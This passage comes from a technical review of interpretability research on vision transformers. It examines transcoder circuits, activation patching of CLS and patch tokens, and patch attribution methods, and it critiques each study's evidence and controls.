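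Because a CLT can skip layers, it can also produce misleading circuits. Suppose a model uses feature A to compute B, then B to compute C. A CLT can learn to predict both B and C directly from A, so B no longer appears to contribute to C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small model of a Boolean function whose true circuit is known, and shows that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. A CLT can therefore predict every activation well and still give the wrong order of steps, though the evidence from real language models is preliminary.

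### Replacing the MLPs in CLIP

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. The CLTs had 12,288 features per layer, and the version described here kept at most 128 active per token. The researchers replaced the MLPs in a range of layers for the CLS token alone, the patch tokens alone, or both, and let each error pass on to the layers above.

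The table gives ViT-B/32's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The original model scored 61.65%. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Layers replaced | CLS only | Patches only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 61.39% | 61.25% | 61.20% |
| 7–11 | 61.86% | 61.69% | 62.08% |
| 3–11 | 61.69% | 54.20% | 54.84% |
| 0–11 | 61.74% | 51.12% | 51.12% |

Replacing every MLP for the CLS token left accuracy intact, but replacing every MLP for the patch tokens lowered it by about ten points. This drop varied a lot between models and datasets. On ImageNet-100, it was nearly 12 points for ViT-B/32 but only three for ViT-B/16.

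Transcoders restricted to one layer did about as well as CLTs. They did slightly worse at replacing only the CLS computations and slightly better at replacing every MLP for all tokens (53.89% against 51.12% on CIFAR-100). Chatzoudis and colleagues chose CLTs for the rest of the paper because they show how much each layer contributes to later ones.

Many predictions also changed even when accuracy stayed stable. Replacing every MLP for CLS alone changed 10.4% of the CIFAR-100 predictions, but about as many became correct as became wrong. Replacing the patches' MLPs in all layers changed 35.2%.

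The CLT may do well on CLS because it is a good substitute for what the MLPs do there, or because the MLPs do little to CLS that affects the prediction. There is reason to suspect the second, since accuracy fell by only about one point when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs in a larger CLIP model with their averages. A substitute that ignored the image might therefore also do well.

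The comparison is also uneven. ViT-B/32 has 49 patch tokens and one CLS token, so the CLS-only test replaces only 2% of the MLP computations. Errors in patch tokens can spread to other patches before reaching CLS.

To help separate the explanations, one could replace each MLP's output on CLS with its average over many images and then run the remaining layers normally. If accuracy stayed near 61.65%, the CLS-only test would be almost no evidence of the CLT's quality. If it fell to 40%, the CLT must have reproduced something the model's accuracy depends on. Repeating this for the patches would show how much of the accuracy loss the CLT prevents there. Chatzoudis and colleagues did not report such a control.

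The CLT's reconstructions were worst around layers 7 to 9, yet replacing the MLPs in layers 7 to 11 for all patches did not reduce accuracy. Either the errors there were harmless or the model hardly needed those MLPs' computations for this task. The early patch MLPs appear to matter much more, although replacing them also gives errors more layers in which to build up.

### Which layers get the credit

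To measure how much layer $i$ contributes to the predicted MLP output at layer $j$, Chatzoudis and colleagues project its contribution $c_{i\to j}=z_iW_{\text{dec}}^{i\to j}$ onto the full prediction:

$$C_{i\to j}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\langle c_{i\to j}^{(t)},\,\hat y_j^{(t)}\rangle}{\|\hat y_j^{(t)}\|^2}\right].$$

The average runs over images and the $T$ tokens of interest. The scores for one target layer add up to one, and a negative score means a layer's contribution partly opposes the total.

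For patch tokens, most of the credit went to the target layer itself and some to its neighbours. For CLS, the credit was spread over many layers, and some early layers scored at least as high as the target layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the final CLS representation collects information across the network's whole depth.

The score may not support that conclusion, because it also counts the part of the output that is the same for every image. Suppose the last MLP writes $(10,1)$ into CLS for cats and $(10,-1)$ for dogs. An early layer that supplies the constant 10 gets 99% of the credit, and the layer that distinguishes cats from dogs gets 1%. This could easily happen with CLS, which starts out identical for every image. The CLT's decoder equation also has no bias term, so features have to supply any constant part of the output. Subtracting the average output across images before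 computing the scores would show how much of the early layers' credit is specific to the image.

The researchers tested the scores on the final MLP of ViT-B/32. For each image, they ranked the source layers and either removed the highest-scoring one or kept only the top four of 12. These are the accuracies with rankings based on CLS:

| Final MLP output | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
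| Original | 61.65% | 43.12% | 80.42% |
| Full CLT prediction | 61.31% | 43.26% | 80.54% |
| Without the top source layer | 59.91% | 42.78% | 74.86% |
| Top four source layers only | 60.72% | 43.00% | 80.48% |

The support is clearest on ImageNet-100, where removing the top-ranked layer's contribution lowered accuracy by nearly six points, while removing those of eight lower-ranked layers barely changed it. On CIFAR-100 the two losses were 1.4 and 0.6 points, and on COCO neither exceeded half a point. Removing the top-ranked layer's contribution noticeably changed the class probabilities on COCO, but rarely changed the answer enough to affect accuracy.

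The researchers did not compare these losses with the effect of removing a random layer or keeping four random ones. The test also sets contributions to zero, which could harm the model by removing a large constant, even if that constant carried no information about the class. Replacing each contribution with its average would avoid this.

Another limit is that the CLT processes each token separately. When an early layer gets credit for a late CLS output, it is therefore because the CLS token's own early features help predict that output. Information that CLS reads from patches in the intervening layers enters only through the features of later layers, with no record of which patches it came from. Attention runs normally in the replacement model, but Chatzoudis and colleagues leave its role in the circuit to future work.

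### Abstract labels and concrete cues

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, by Jing Ding and colleagues, uses transcoders to trace how individual features contribute to a prediction. The researchers hypothesise that the model recognises an abstract concept by first detecting concrete things related to it, such as a red face and flames in an icon for "angry". They call this metonymic grounding, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for something related to it.

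They selected 1,355 words that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture, such as "chemistry", and collected 269,610 icons. They traced circuits for 3,000 images. A third contained no text spelling the label, a third consisted mainly of such text, and a third combined text and pictures. Each group covered 100 concepts, with ten images per concept. The main model was a CLIP ViT-B/32, which chose the right concept for 74.3% of the images.

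Replacing all 12 MLPs with transcoders lowered this only to 72.9%, a much smaller loss than Chatzoudis and colleagues found when they replaced the MLPs for all tokens. The studies differ in both task and sparsity. Ding and colleagues allowed 1,024 active features per token, eight times as many as in the CLTs and a third of the number of neurons in the original MLP. Allowing more features makes the replacement more accurate but leaves many more to explain.

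To label the features, the researchers asked GPT-5-nano which concrete things were visible in each icon. They matched each feature to the words whose presence best correlated with its activation, then discarded words for things absent from the image being analyzed. For example, a feature that responds to both red things and circles gets the label "red" in an image without circles. This filtering makes circuits easier to read, but it also guarantees that every label describes something in the image.

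### MassFlow

Each edge in these graphs has the weight $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,\partial a_t/\partial a_s$. To rank features, Ding and colleagues discard negative edges, give the target logit a credit of 1, and pass the credit backwards in proportion to the edge weights:

$$\mathrm{MF}(s)=\sum_{t}\frac{A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{s'}A_{s'\to t}}\;\mathrm{MF}(t).$$

As an example, let the logit for "angry" receive 6 from a fire feature and 2 from a face feature. Fire then has a MassFlow of 0.75 and face has 0.25. If red and a pointed shape feed into fire with weights 3 and 1, while red and a circle feed into face with weights 1 and 3, red gets

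$$0.75\times\tfrac34+0.25\times\tfrac14=0.625.$$

The pointed shape and the circle get 0.1875 each. A blue feature that suppresses fire gets nothing, however strong its effect.

In CLIP's circuits, MassFlow was highest in layers 0–1 and 4–5 and fell sharply after layer 6. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the important routes form early, but the measure favours early layers. If a circuit had one feature in each of 12 layers, and the logit and every feature received equal input from the embedding and each earlier layer, the last layer's feature would have a MassFlow of 1/13 and the first layer's 1/2, purely because of their positions. A high value in the first layers is therefore weak evidence that they matter most, though this bias doesn't explain the second peak at layers 4–5.

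Colours and simple shapes made up the largest share of features along the circuits in every layer, while the shares of objects, abstract ideas and text grew with depth. Three people checked a sample of these automatically assigned categories, and where a majority agreed on a category, it matched the automatic one in 84.6% of cases. The features' similarity in meaning to the target did not always rise steadily. It peaked early on some paths and fell before rising again on others.

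Icons with written labels activated a separate route, from visual features such as black strokes to features for text or fonts. The route was much weaker in DINOv2, as expected for a model trained without captions. DINOv2 has no text encoder to provide a target, so the researchers used either the average image vector of each concept or a combination of features associated with the concept.

### Do the cues explain the prediction?

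Three annotators judged 300 links between high-MassFlow cues and their targets. Where a majority agreed, the cue had a specific relation to the target, such as fire standing for anger, in 74.6% of links, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired cues with the wrong targets. Metonymy, a stricter category, accounted for 45.6%.

This shows that the cues fit their concepts, but not that they fit because of MassFlow. Icons for "angry" mostly contain things related to anger, and the labels can only name things in the icon, so even a randomly chosen active feature might get a fitting label. A better test would compare high-MassFlow and low-MassFlow features from the same image.

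To test whether the model had simply learned which words appear together in captions, Ding and colleagues also compared each cue's MassFlow with how strongly the cue and the target word were associated in DataComp-1B, the model's training captions. The average rank correlation was only 0.07, and very few concepts had a significant correlation after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that caption statistics cannot adequately explain the circuits. But noise in the labels or in MassFlow would also weaken the correlation, so training on captions may matter more than this result suggests.

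The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers added random noise to the outputs of the circuit's features, starting with the paths that carried the most flow. Disturbing half of the MassFlow with noise of scale 3 cut the probability of the correct label to about a seventh. At scale 4, the negative log-likelihood of the correct label rose by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit they disturbed. Disturbing the same number of randomly chosen features outside the circuit raised it by at most 0.006.

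That difference is striking, but the two groups of features may differ in more than their place in the circuit. About 95% of features are inactive in a given image, so most of the random ones probably contributed nothing anyway. A stricter control would match the random features to the circuit's features in activation strength as well as number.

In the recovery test, the researchers kept the circuit intact and disturbed every other feature. The target score was then close to its level with all features disturbed, and no better than when they kept a random circuit of the same size. They then restored features outside the circuit, strongest first. The score reached 50% of its original value with 3% restored and 98% with 4% restored. When they disturbed the circuit and kept a random one, restoring the other features did not help.

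Ding and colleagues describe the circuit as a necessary backbone that needs only a small complement, but the complement is small only relative to the whole dictionary. The transcoders have 589,824 features, so the 4% that are restored come to about 23,600, while an average circuit has 162. Since only about 5% of features are active in an image, the restored features may include most of the active ones. The circuit seems to be necessary for the prediction, but it is far from sufficient by the definition of faithfulness used for other ViT circuits.

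The paper acknowledges that information outside the circuit contributes, and that transcoders only approximate the model. It also notes that icons are much simpler than photographs, and that their conventions cover only some ways to depict an abstract idea.

### Keeping track of position

Ding and colleagues average feature activations over the patches, as the residual replacement model does, so their graph doesn't show whether the flames have to be on the head. It also doesn't show how the information reaches CLS, because the edge weights follow the residual stream of a single token. They refer to Dunefsky and colleagues for the paths through attention that would connect a patch's features to CLS.

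Attribution graphs in language models avoid this by giving each feature a separate node at every position. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended them to Gemma-3-4B, which answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns an image into 4,096 patch tokens, pools them into 256 image tokens, and passes these to a language model. The transcoders are in the language model, so an edge can connect a feature on one image token to a feature on another image token or on a word.

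Yang and colleagues used such graphs to change a model's answer. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers, and activated features from the circuit for a picture of Earth. Later features and the output switched to Earth. This was a single example in a model whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders. Human experts had selected and grouped the features.

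Even these graphs don't show how a ViT combines its patches, because they begin after the vision encoder has finished. An image token's position also doesn't reliably indicate its content. Yang and colleagues used the encoder's attention maps to see what each token might represent, but found that the maps sometimes failed to highlight the relevant region.

The same approach could work inside a ViT. Ignoring layer normalisation, feature $s$ on patch $j$ contributes

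$$z_{s,j}\,A^h_{0j}\;f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t\,\top}W^h_OW^h_V\,f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s}$$

to feature $t$ on CLS through head $h$. This would show which patch's "fire" feature reached CLS and through which head. ViT-B/32 has only 50 tokens, so the number of positions should not be an obstacle. The graph would still take the attention weight $A^h_{0j}$ as given and leave open why CLS attended to that patch. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training and tracing CLTs, list the same limitation for current attribution graphs. For language models, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have begun to address it by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding these to the graph.

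## When patch tokens and the CLS token control the output

A transcoder graph describes a model whose original MLPs have been replaced, whereas activation patching doesn't change the model's weights. Repeating the patching at each layer shows at which depths a token can still change the prediction. In the ViTs studied this way, patching CLS changes the prediction only near the end of the network, although a probe can often decode the answer from CLS much earlier.

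### A model trained to count shapes

The most detailed example is Huang and Chang's counting model. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 ImageNet classifier to count between one and ten black shapes. Each shape is either a square that fills one patch or a rectangle that fills three, so the number of black patches doesn't determine the count. The dataset has 100 images for each count, with a quarter held back for testing. After 225 epochs, the model counted correctly in every training and test image.

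In Huang and Chang's main example, the clean image contains a square and a rectangle, and the model outputs "two". The corrupted image lacks the rectangle, and the model outputs "one". They copied activations between the two runs in six ways, one layer at a time, and measured the difference between the logits for "two" and "one".

| Copied activation | Copied into | Change in answer | Where it worked |
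|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | One-shape image | 1 → 2 | Early layers |
| Empty patches where the rectangle had been | Two-shape image | 2 → 1 | Early layers |
| Square, from the two-shape image | One-shape image | 1 → 2 | Middle layers |
| Square, from the one-shape image | Two-shape image | 2 → 1 | Middle layers |
| CLS, from the two-shape image | One-shape image | 1 → 2 | Last layers |
| CLS, from the one-shape image | Two-shape image | 2 → 1 | Last layers |

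The first two results are unsurprising because, early in the network, a patch token mostly describes its own patch. Copying in the rectangle's tokens therefore has much the same effect as drawing a rectangle in the image.

The results for the square are more surprising, because the square is the same in both images. Its token enters the first layer as the same vector in both runs, so any later difference must come from other tokens. By the middle layers, that difference is large enough to change the answer, so the square's token must contain information about the rest of the image that later layers use.

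The architecture dictates part of this pattern. CLS starts out identical in both runs, so swapping it before the first layer can't do anything. After the last layer, swapping CLS must transfer the answer and swapping patch tokens can't have any effect, because CLS is the classifier's only input. Beyond this, the experiment shows the depth at which control passes from the patch tokens to CLS, and a middle stage in which an unchanged shape can alter the count.

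In the middle layers, the square's token from the two-shape image could change the answer, but the rectangle's tokens from the same run no longer could. This difference remains unexplained. If every token on a shape held the total count by then, both should have changed the answer.

### What a probe can read from the same tokens

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count from three kinds of token: patches on a shape, background patches and CLS. In the early layers, all three probes did badly. In the middle layers, accuracy on CLS rose sharply to over 90%. Accuracy on the shapes' tokens improved more slowly and passed 90% only in the last layers, where the count was also highly decodable from background tokens.

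The probe results therefore don't match the swap results, in either direction. In the middle layers, the count is easy to decode from CLS, but CLS doesn't affect the answer. The shapes' tokens do affect it, though they are hard to decode. By the last layers, the shapes' tokens are easy to decode but no longer affect the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a language model, where many of the features a truthfulness probe relied on had little effect on the model's behaviour.

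The low scores for the shapes' tokens in the middle layers may be partly due to too little training data. The researchers sampled one token of each kind per image, so each probe had about 750 training examples with 768 coordinates each. The high scores for CLS don't have this problem, because too little data would lower accuracy on new images.

### Three and four shapes

The square's token might hold the other image's total, or only some evidence that there is more to count. Either would turn "one" into "two", so it is hard to tell them apart using counts of one and two.

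Images with more shapes separate these possibilities. In one test, the clean image had a rectangle and two squares, and the corrupted image had only the rectangle. Copying in the clean run's rectangle at layers 7–8 (counting from 0) raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. Also copying one of the squares still gave only two. In a second test, the corrupted image had only the two squares. Copying both squares from the clean run at layers 6–9 raised the answer from two to the full count of three.

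Another clean image had a rectangle and three squares, and its corrupted version had only the rectangle. Patching in the clean rectangle raised the answer to "two" at layers 6–8 and had no effect from layer 9 on. Patching in the rectangle and one square together produced "three" at layers 6–7, "two" at layer 8 and "one" after that. Patching in the rectangle and any two of the squares never restored the full count of four.

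In most of these cases, the shapes' tokens pushed the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it. Huang and Chang take this as a sign that the middle-layer tokens hold an inaccurate count, which fits the weak probe results. But each token could also hold an accurate count that later layers combine with evidence from many other tokens, most of which still come from the corrupted run. Copying in the background tokens as well would help distinguish the two explanations. The only background tokens copied in the six experiments were those at the missing shape's position.

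### Why an early swap of CLS has no effect

A probe can read the count from CLS in the middle layers, but replacing CLS there doesn't make the model's answer change to match. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing new information from the patches into CLS at that depth. Because the patches in the target run still represent the target image, the information CLS then reads from them would replace the swapped-in count.

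The residual stream is a sum, so later layers add to the CLS vector without erasing what it already contains. Patching CLS at layer $\ell$ replaces its vector $x_0^{\ell}$, but most of what attention writes into it in each later layer still comes from the target's patches. Suppose the new vector contains one unit of evidence for "two", and later layers add five units for "one". The evidence for "two" is still there, but the model predicts "one" because the evidence for it is larger.

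Another possible explanation is that the probe finds the count along a direction that the rest of the model does not use. The swap would then fail even if CLS read nothing more from the patches.

An experiment could tell these apart by replacing $a^k$ with its average over many images in every layer $k$ after $\ell$ and letting the MLPs run normally. The final CLS vector would then depend on the image only through $x_0^{\ell}$, so the experiment doesn't require a second image. If the model still counts correctly when $\ell$ is a middle layer, the count in CLS is usable, and information later read from the patches must override it after a swap. If the model fails, the later layers can't turn what the probe found into an answer without further input from the patches. In the first case, researchers could swap CLS and then restore the real $a^k$ one layer at a time to find where the target's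 count overrides the swapped-in count.

Huang and Chang did not run such a test, but *What's in the Image?* (2024) used a related intervention on vision-language models. It blocked information flow from image tokens to text tokens from a chosen layer onwards.

Sanghavi measured how quickly a patched signal for distance to the camera fades in patch tokens. Using 20 pairs of images with very different distances, Sanghavi swapped only the part of each patch token that lies along a distance probe's direction, then measured how far the outputs of later probes shifted towards those for the other image. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% of the effect remained one layer later. After a swap at layer 8, 76% remained one layer later and 18% remained at layer 12.

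Sanghavi concludes that the model partly recomputes distance at each layer instead of only passing it along. This would make overwriting in CLS more plausible. However, each layer has its own probe direction, so the effect would also seem to fade if the model kept the information but moved it to a new direction. Sanghavi also acknowledges that the experiments don't show that the classifier uses distance.

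Huang and Chang call their account preliminary, and it rests on a single fine-tuned checkpoint. They patched 20 image pairs and report that the patterns held generally, but give no figures for how much the pairs varied. Their task may also exaggerate how much information tokens exchange, because counting requires evidence from every shape, while a few patches may be enough to recognise a zebra. They swapped whole tokens and did not identify which heads carry the count, so the study shows roughly when information moves but doesn't provide a circuit with nodes and edges.

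### Shuffling CLS in ordinary classifiers

The result for CLS also appears in models that classify photographs. *Lab Note: Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used*, a blog post from January 2026, describes tests of five pre-trained models on ImageNet. Each test shuffled the CLS tokens among a batch of 128 images at a chosen layer, so almost every image continued with another image's CLS token. This is activation patching with a random source image, and it ensures that each replacement CLS token is one the model actually produced.

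Linear probes predicted the label from CLS with gradually increasing accuracy at deeper layers, but shuffling CLS reduced the models' accuracy only in the last layers.

How well this result supports the subtitle depends on how each model produces its output. Only some of the five models rely on CLS alone. The DeiT model averages CLS with a second special token, and DINOv2's classifier uses CLS together with the average of the patch tokens, so the paper repeats the test on these two models with the inputs other than CLS switched off. For CLIP, the paper's classifier used only the average of the patch tokens, and shuffling CLS made little difference at any depth. We can infer little from this about CLIP's usual image vector, which comes from CLS.

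The test also doesn't support a claim as strong as "not used." After a shuffle at layer 5, CLS can still read the correct image's patch tokens for several more layers. The test therefore shows that the model can recover from losing what CLS held at layer 5, but not that this information has no effect in a normal run, where it agrees with what CLS reads later. Accuracy may also have missed partial effects.

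### Keeping CLS out until the last layer

Ghiasi and colleagues gave CLS much less opportunity to recover by leaving it out of layers 1–11 of their ViT-B/16 and inserting it at layer 12. The inserted vector came from running the model on CLS without any patches, so it held no information about the image.

| ImageNet accuracy | Top 1 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| CLS inserted at layer 12 | 78.61% | 94.18% |
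| Classifier applied to one final patch token, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Same, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

With a single attention block in which to read the image, CLS still reached 93% of the intact model's top-1 accuracy, without any retraining.

The classifier's success on single patch tokens contradicts *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, where probes on individual patch tokens did very badly in a ViT trained with CLS. That paper presents this as evidence that CLS is crucial for aggregating class information. The difference may come partly from the probes. Researchers who later reproduced them used ten training images per class, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues used the model's own, fully trained classifier.

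The loss of 5.6 points is harder to interpret than the accuracy that remains. The intervention stops CLS from collecting information in the first 11 layers, and it also stops patches from using information from CLS. The model also wasn't trained under these conditions. Any of these could account for the loss, so it doesn't measure how much of the answer CLS normally builds up early.

Training a model with a late CLS token removes the last of these problems. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) did this with DeiT-Small, a supervised ViT with 12 layers. With CLS present from the start, the model reached 79.9% on ImageNet. Inserting CLS after 2, 4 or 8 layers gave 80.0%, after 10 layers 80.5%, and after 11 layers 80.3%. The last version gives CLS as few layers as Ghiasi's intervention did, without losing accuracy, so much of Ghiasi's 5.6-point loss may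 come from running a model in conditions it wasn't trained for. Touvron and colleagues think an early CLS token is slightly harmful because the same weights then have to guide the exchange between patches and prepare a summary for the classifier. The differences are small, so I wouldn't put much weight on the improvement.

In a larger, self-supervised model, the late design did reduce accuracy. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026, *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*) trained a DINOv2 ViT-L in which CLS reads the patches only in two extra layers at the end. A linear classifier on its output reached 84.0%, compared with 85.3% for the standard design. When they also added learned biases to each head's keys and values, which prevents patch tokens with abnormally large norms, the gap shrank to 85.2% versus 85.4%. Perhaps an early CLS token helps such models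 more by giving heads a token they can attend to without harm than by collecting evidence about the class, but this experiment can't establish that.

These training experiments show that a ViT can work without an early CLS token. The interventions test how a model that has one uses it.

### Applying the final classifier to earlier tokens

If CLS can get nearly everything it needs at the end, the patch tokens must hold it by then. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, traced how this comes about by applying the model's final classifier to tokens at every depth. For a token $x$ and the matrix of class vectors $E$, they compute the scores $Ex$, sort the classes from highest to lowest, and define

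$$r = 1-\frac{\text{number of classes ranked above the correct one}}{\text{number of classes}}.$$

The token's class identifiability, $r$, is 1 if the correct class scores highest and 0.95 if 50 of 1,000 classes score higher than the correct one.

Average identifiability rose with depth for both CLS and patch tokens in all seven ViTs tested, and it varied more among patch tokens. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the correct class ranked first for 67% of the patch tokens. Patches on the object reached high scores earlier than patches on the background, but both scored highly in the deeper layers.

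Accuracy can be low even when $r$ is high. In a ViT-B/16 example from *Lab Note*, the final classifier picked the right class from CLS at layer 5 only about 10% of the time, although identifiability was already around 95%. Probes trained separately for each layer did much better, which suggests that CLS represents the label differently at different depths. A low score from the final classifier therefore doesn't show that CLS lacks information about the label.

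Vilas and colleagues also intervened on ViT-B/32 to test where patches get their class information. When they stopped patches from attending to each other, the share of final patch tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. The share didn't change when they stopped patches from attending to CLS. Patches evidently need information from each other, but not from CLS, to represent the class. If the same holds for ViT-B/16, the loss in Ghiasi's experiment probably comes more from CLS having only one layer in which to attend to the patches than from patches lacking access to CLS.

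They then removed tokens from the input. Without the background tokens, the share of object tokens that represented the correct class fell from 71.91% to 44.70%. Without the object tokens, 38.68% of background tokens still represented the correct class, down from 56.24%. A patch token can therefore represent "zebra" because of the savannah, without any information from the zebra's patches.

*FlowCut* (2025) studied attention maps in the image encoder of a vision-language model and found that patches in shallow layers attend mainly to their neighbours and to CLS. It infers that CLS must pass information between distant patches. The attention maps make this inference reasonable, but they can't show whether patches depend on this route. The intervention by Vilas and colleagues suggests that patches in ViT-B/32 don't depend on it, at least for information about the class. Larger models may differ,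 and *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) argues that repeated reading from CLS can make patch tokens lose their local character.

The same projection roughly shows what each layer adds. Vilas and colleagues compared a token's top class with the top class from the output of the latest attention block or MLP alone. In the early layers of ViT-B/32, the token's top class usually matched neither, as expected if the token combined many small contributions. The match with the attention block was highest in the last layer, and the match with the MLP was highest in the second-to-last layer. These are also the last layers where each can add information from the patches to the prediction, because the final MLP's changes to patch tokens never reach CLS.

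Lastly, they tested whether the model relies most on the patch tokens from which the class is easiest to decode. They trained a probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, ranked the patches by how well the probes identified the class, and removed them in that order. At some depths, the probes decoded the class more accurately than the final classifier did, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches the model needed. A ranking from the projection method did, and the model kept its accuracy with up to 60% of the patches removed. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the projection ranking was designed to measure influence. It used gradients to estimate how the CLS token's class score would change if that token attended more to a patch, while the probe scores only measured how well the class could be decoded from each patch.

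### Gradual build-up and late control

The literature seems to contain two accounts of CLS. In one, CLS accumulates information about the image throughout the network. The probes in *Lab Note* and the rising identifiability support this, as does Chatzoudis and colleagues' finding that credit for CLS is spread over many layers of their transcoders. In the other account, CLS holds little information about the image until the end of the network. The CLS swaps and Ghiasi's isolation test support this view. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) also reports that in the middle layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14, a probe reads the class less well from CLS than from ordinary patch tokens, and that CLS overtakes them only in the final layers.

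Most of these findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Information can be present in CLS at layer 6 and still make up a small part of the final vector, if later layers write much more. It can also contribute to the prediction without being necessary, as long as the patches still hold the same evidence and later layers can copy it into CLS again. On this reading, the information a probe can find in CLS builds up gradually, but replacing the CLS token changes the prediction only in late layers. I think the evidence for ViTs of ordinary size favours this combination over either the gradual or the late account alone.

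The result also depends on what replaces the CLS token. A shuffled CLS token carries evidence for the wrong class, while the constant vector used by Ghiasi and colleagues carries no evidence for any class.
Harm from shuffling therefore shows that CLS influences the output at that depth, whereas harm from the constant vector shows that the output depends on information CLS had already collected. Running both tests at every layer of one model would show how many layers separate the two effects. The existing experiments used different models and, apart from the shuffling test, mostly one model each.

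Which account fits better may also depend on model size. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) compared the CLS vector at each layer of DINOv2 with its final state. In the small, base and large versions, with 21 to 300 million parameters, the similarity stayed low until it jumped at the last layer. In the giant version, with 1.1 billion parameters, it rose smoothly, and the second-to-last state was already close to the final one. In that model, the CLS vector from the previous layer dominated the output, and the last attention block added only a small correction.

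This measurement is descriptive, and a few very large coordinates can dominate the cosine similarity it uses. Lappe and Giese also compared whole sets of images and found that in the larger models, the patches' contribution to CLS in the last layer no longer reflected how the full output arranged the images. Inserting an empty CLS token at the last layer should therefore do far more damage in these models than it did in ViT-B/16, but none of the swapping or isolation experiments included a model of that size.

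## Scoring single patches by inserting their activations

Patching tokens shows at which layers they can change the answer, but not which of an image's 196 patches a particular prediction depends on. To identify those patches, researchers use an attribution map, which scores every patch for one class in one image. The direct contributions to CLS form such a map, but they come from a single run without any intervention.

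### Attention maps, gradients and hidden pixels

The simplest map shows how strongly CLS attends to each patch in the last layer. By then each patch's token also carries information from other patches, so attention rollout is meant to trace attention back to the input. It averages the attention weights over heads, adds a term for the residual connection, and multiplies the matrices across layers. Rollout ignores the information that attention moves between tokens, and it produces the same map for "cat" and "dog" in an image that contains both.

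*What Helps—and What Hurts* compared removing a map's lowest-ranked patches first with removing its highest-ranked ones first. The larger the difference in the model's performance, the better the map. Rollout scored 0.27 on ImageNet, while three methods that take the class into account scored 0.34 to 0.38. The gap was wider on photographs containing two classes of object (0.15 against 0.40 to 0.46).

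Gradient methods measure how the class score responds to a tiny change in a patch. This makes them specific to a class, but a large change can have a very different effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates of patching effects with real patching in robot control models. In one model, the correlation was 0.09 and not significant. For one type of perturbation, the gradients predicted the largest positive effect, but the real effect was negative.

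Hiding pixels, or occlusion, is an intervention, but the model can also respond to the black squares used to hide them. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches of ImageNet images. The predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image hidden, most of its predictions were unrelated to the original class.

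In a ViT, one can remove a patch more cleanly by leaving its token out of the sequence. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small ViT kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually a related one. Their main comparison changes both the network and the way of hiding patches, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

Filling the gap with plausible background, as Żukowska and colleagues do, has a different weakness, because it can leave the model's evidence in place. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recognises huskies by the snow around them. An inpainting model would replace the snow with more snow.

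### Inserting one patch into a blank image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, intervene on activations instead of pixels. Their method, CAAP, has five steps:

1. Run the model on the image $x$ and on a blank white image $x_0$, and store the activations of all tokens at every layer.
2. Pick a patch $i$, and let $S_i$ be the block of 3 × 3 patches centred on it.
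3. Over a chosen range of layers $\mathcal L$, give the patch tokens in $S_i$ their activations from $x$ and all other patch tokens their activations from $x_0$.
4. Recompute CLS as it attends to this mixture. After the last layer in $\mathcal L$, let the inserted tokens run through the remaining layers too.
5. Read the score of class $y$ from CLS, then repeat for every patch.

If $c_i$ is the mixed run for patch $i$ and $h_j^\ell$ is the activation of patch token $j$ at layer $\ell$, then

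$$h_j^{\ell}(c_i)=\begin{cases}h_j^{\ell}(x) & j\in S_i\\ h_j^{\ell}(x_0) & j\notin S_i\end{cases}\quad(\ell\in\mathcal L),\qquad A_i=f(c_i)_y,$$

where $f(c_i)_y$ is the class score and $A_i$ the patch's attribution.

The blank patches keep their stored activations through all layers, so they can't relay information from the inserted tokens to CLS, as they could in ordinary activation patching. CLS can get the evidence only from the inserted tokens, which keeps the score local.

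For ViT-L/16, a direct implementation needs one forward pass for the image and 196 more to score its patches, while the blank run can be reused. Because inserting activations never changes the blank patches, Izadi and colleagues can also compute all the scores in a single pass after the ordinary pass on the image. In this pass, each of the 196 patches has its own copy of CLS, which attends to the inserted tokens in that patch's block and to blank tokens elsewhere, but not to the other copies. Their description of this version carries only the CLS copies forward, so it is unclear how it updates the inserted tokens after the last patched layer. Computing the blank tokens' part of the attention in advance reduces the arithmetic roughly tenfold and barely changes the test results.

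### How many layers and how many patches

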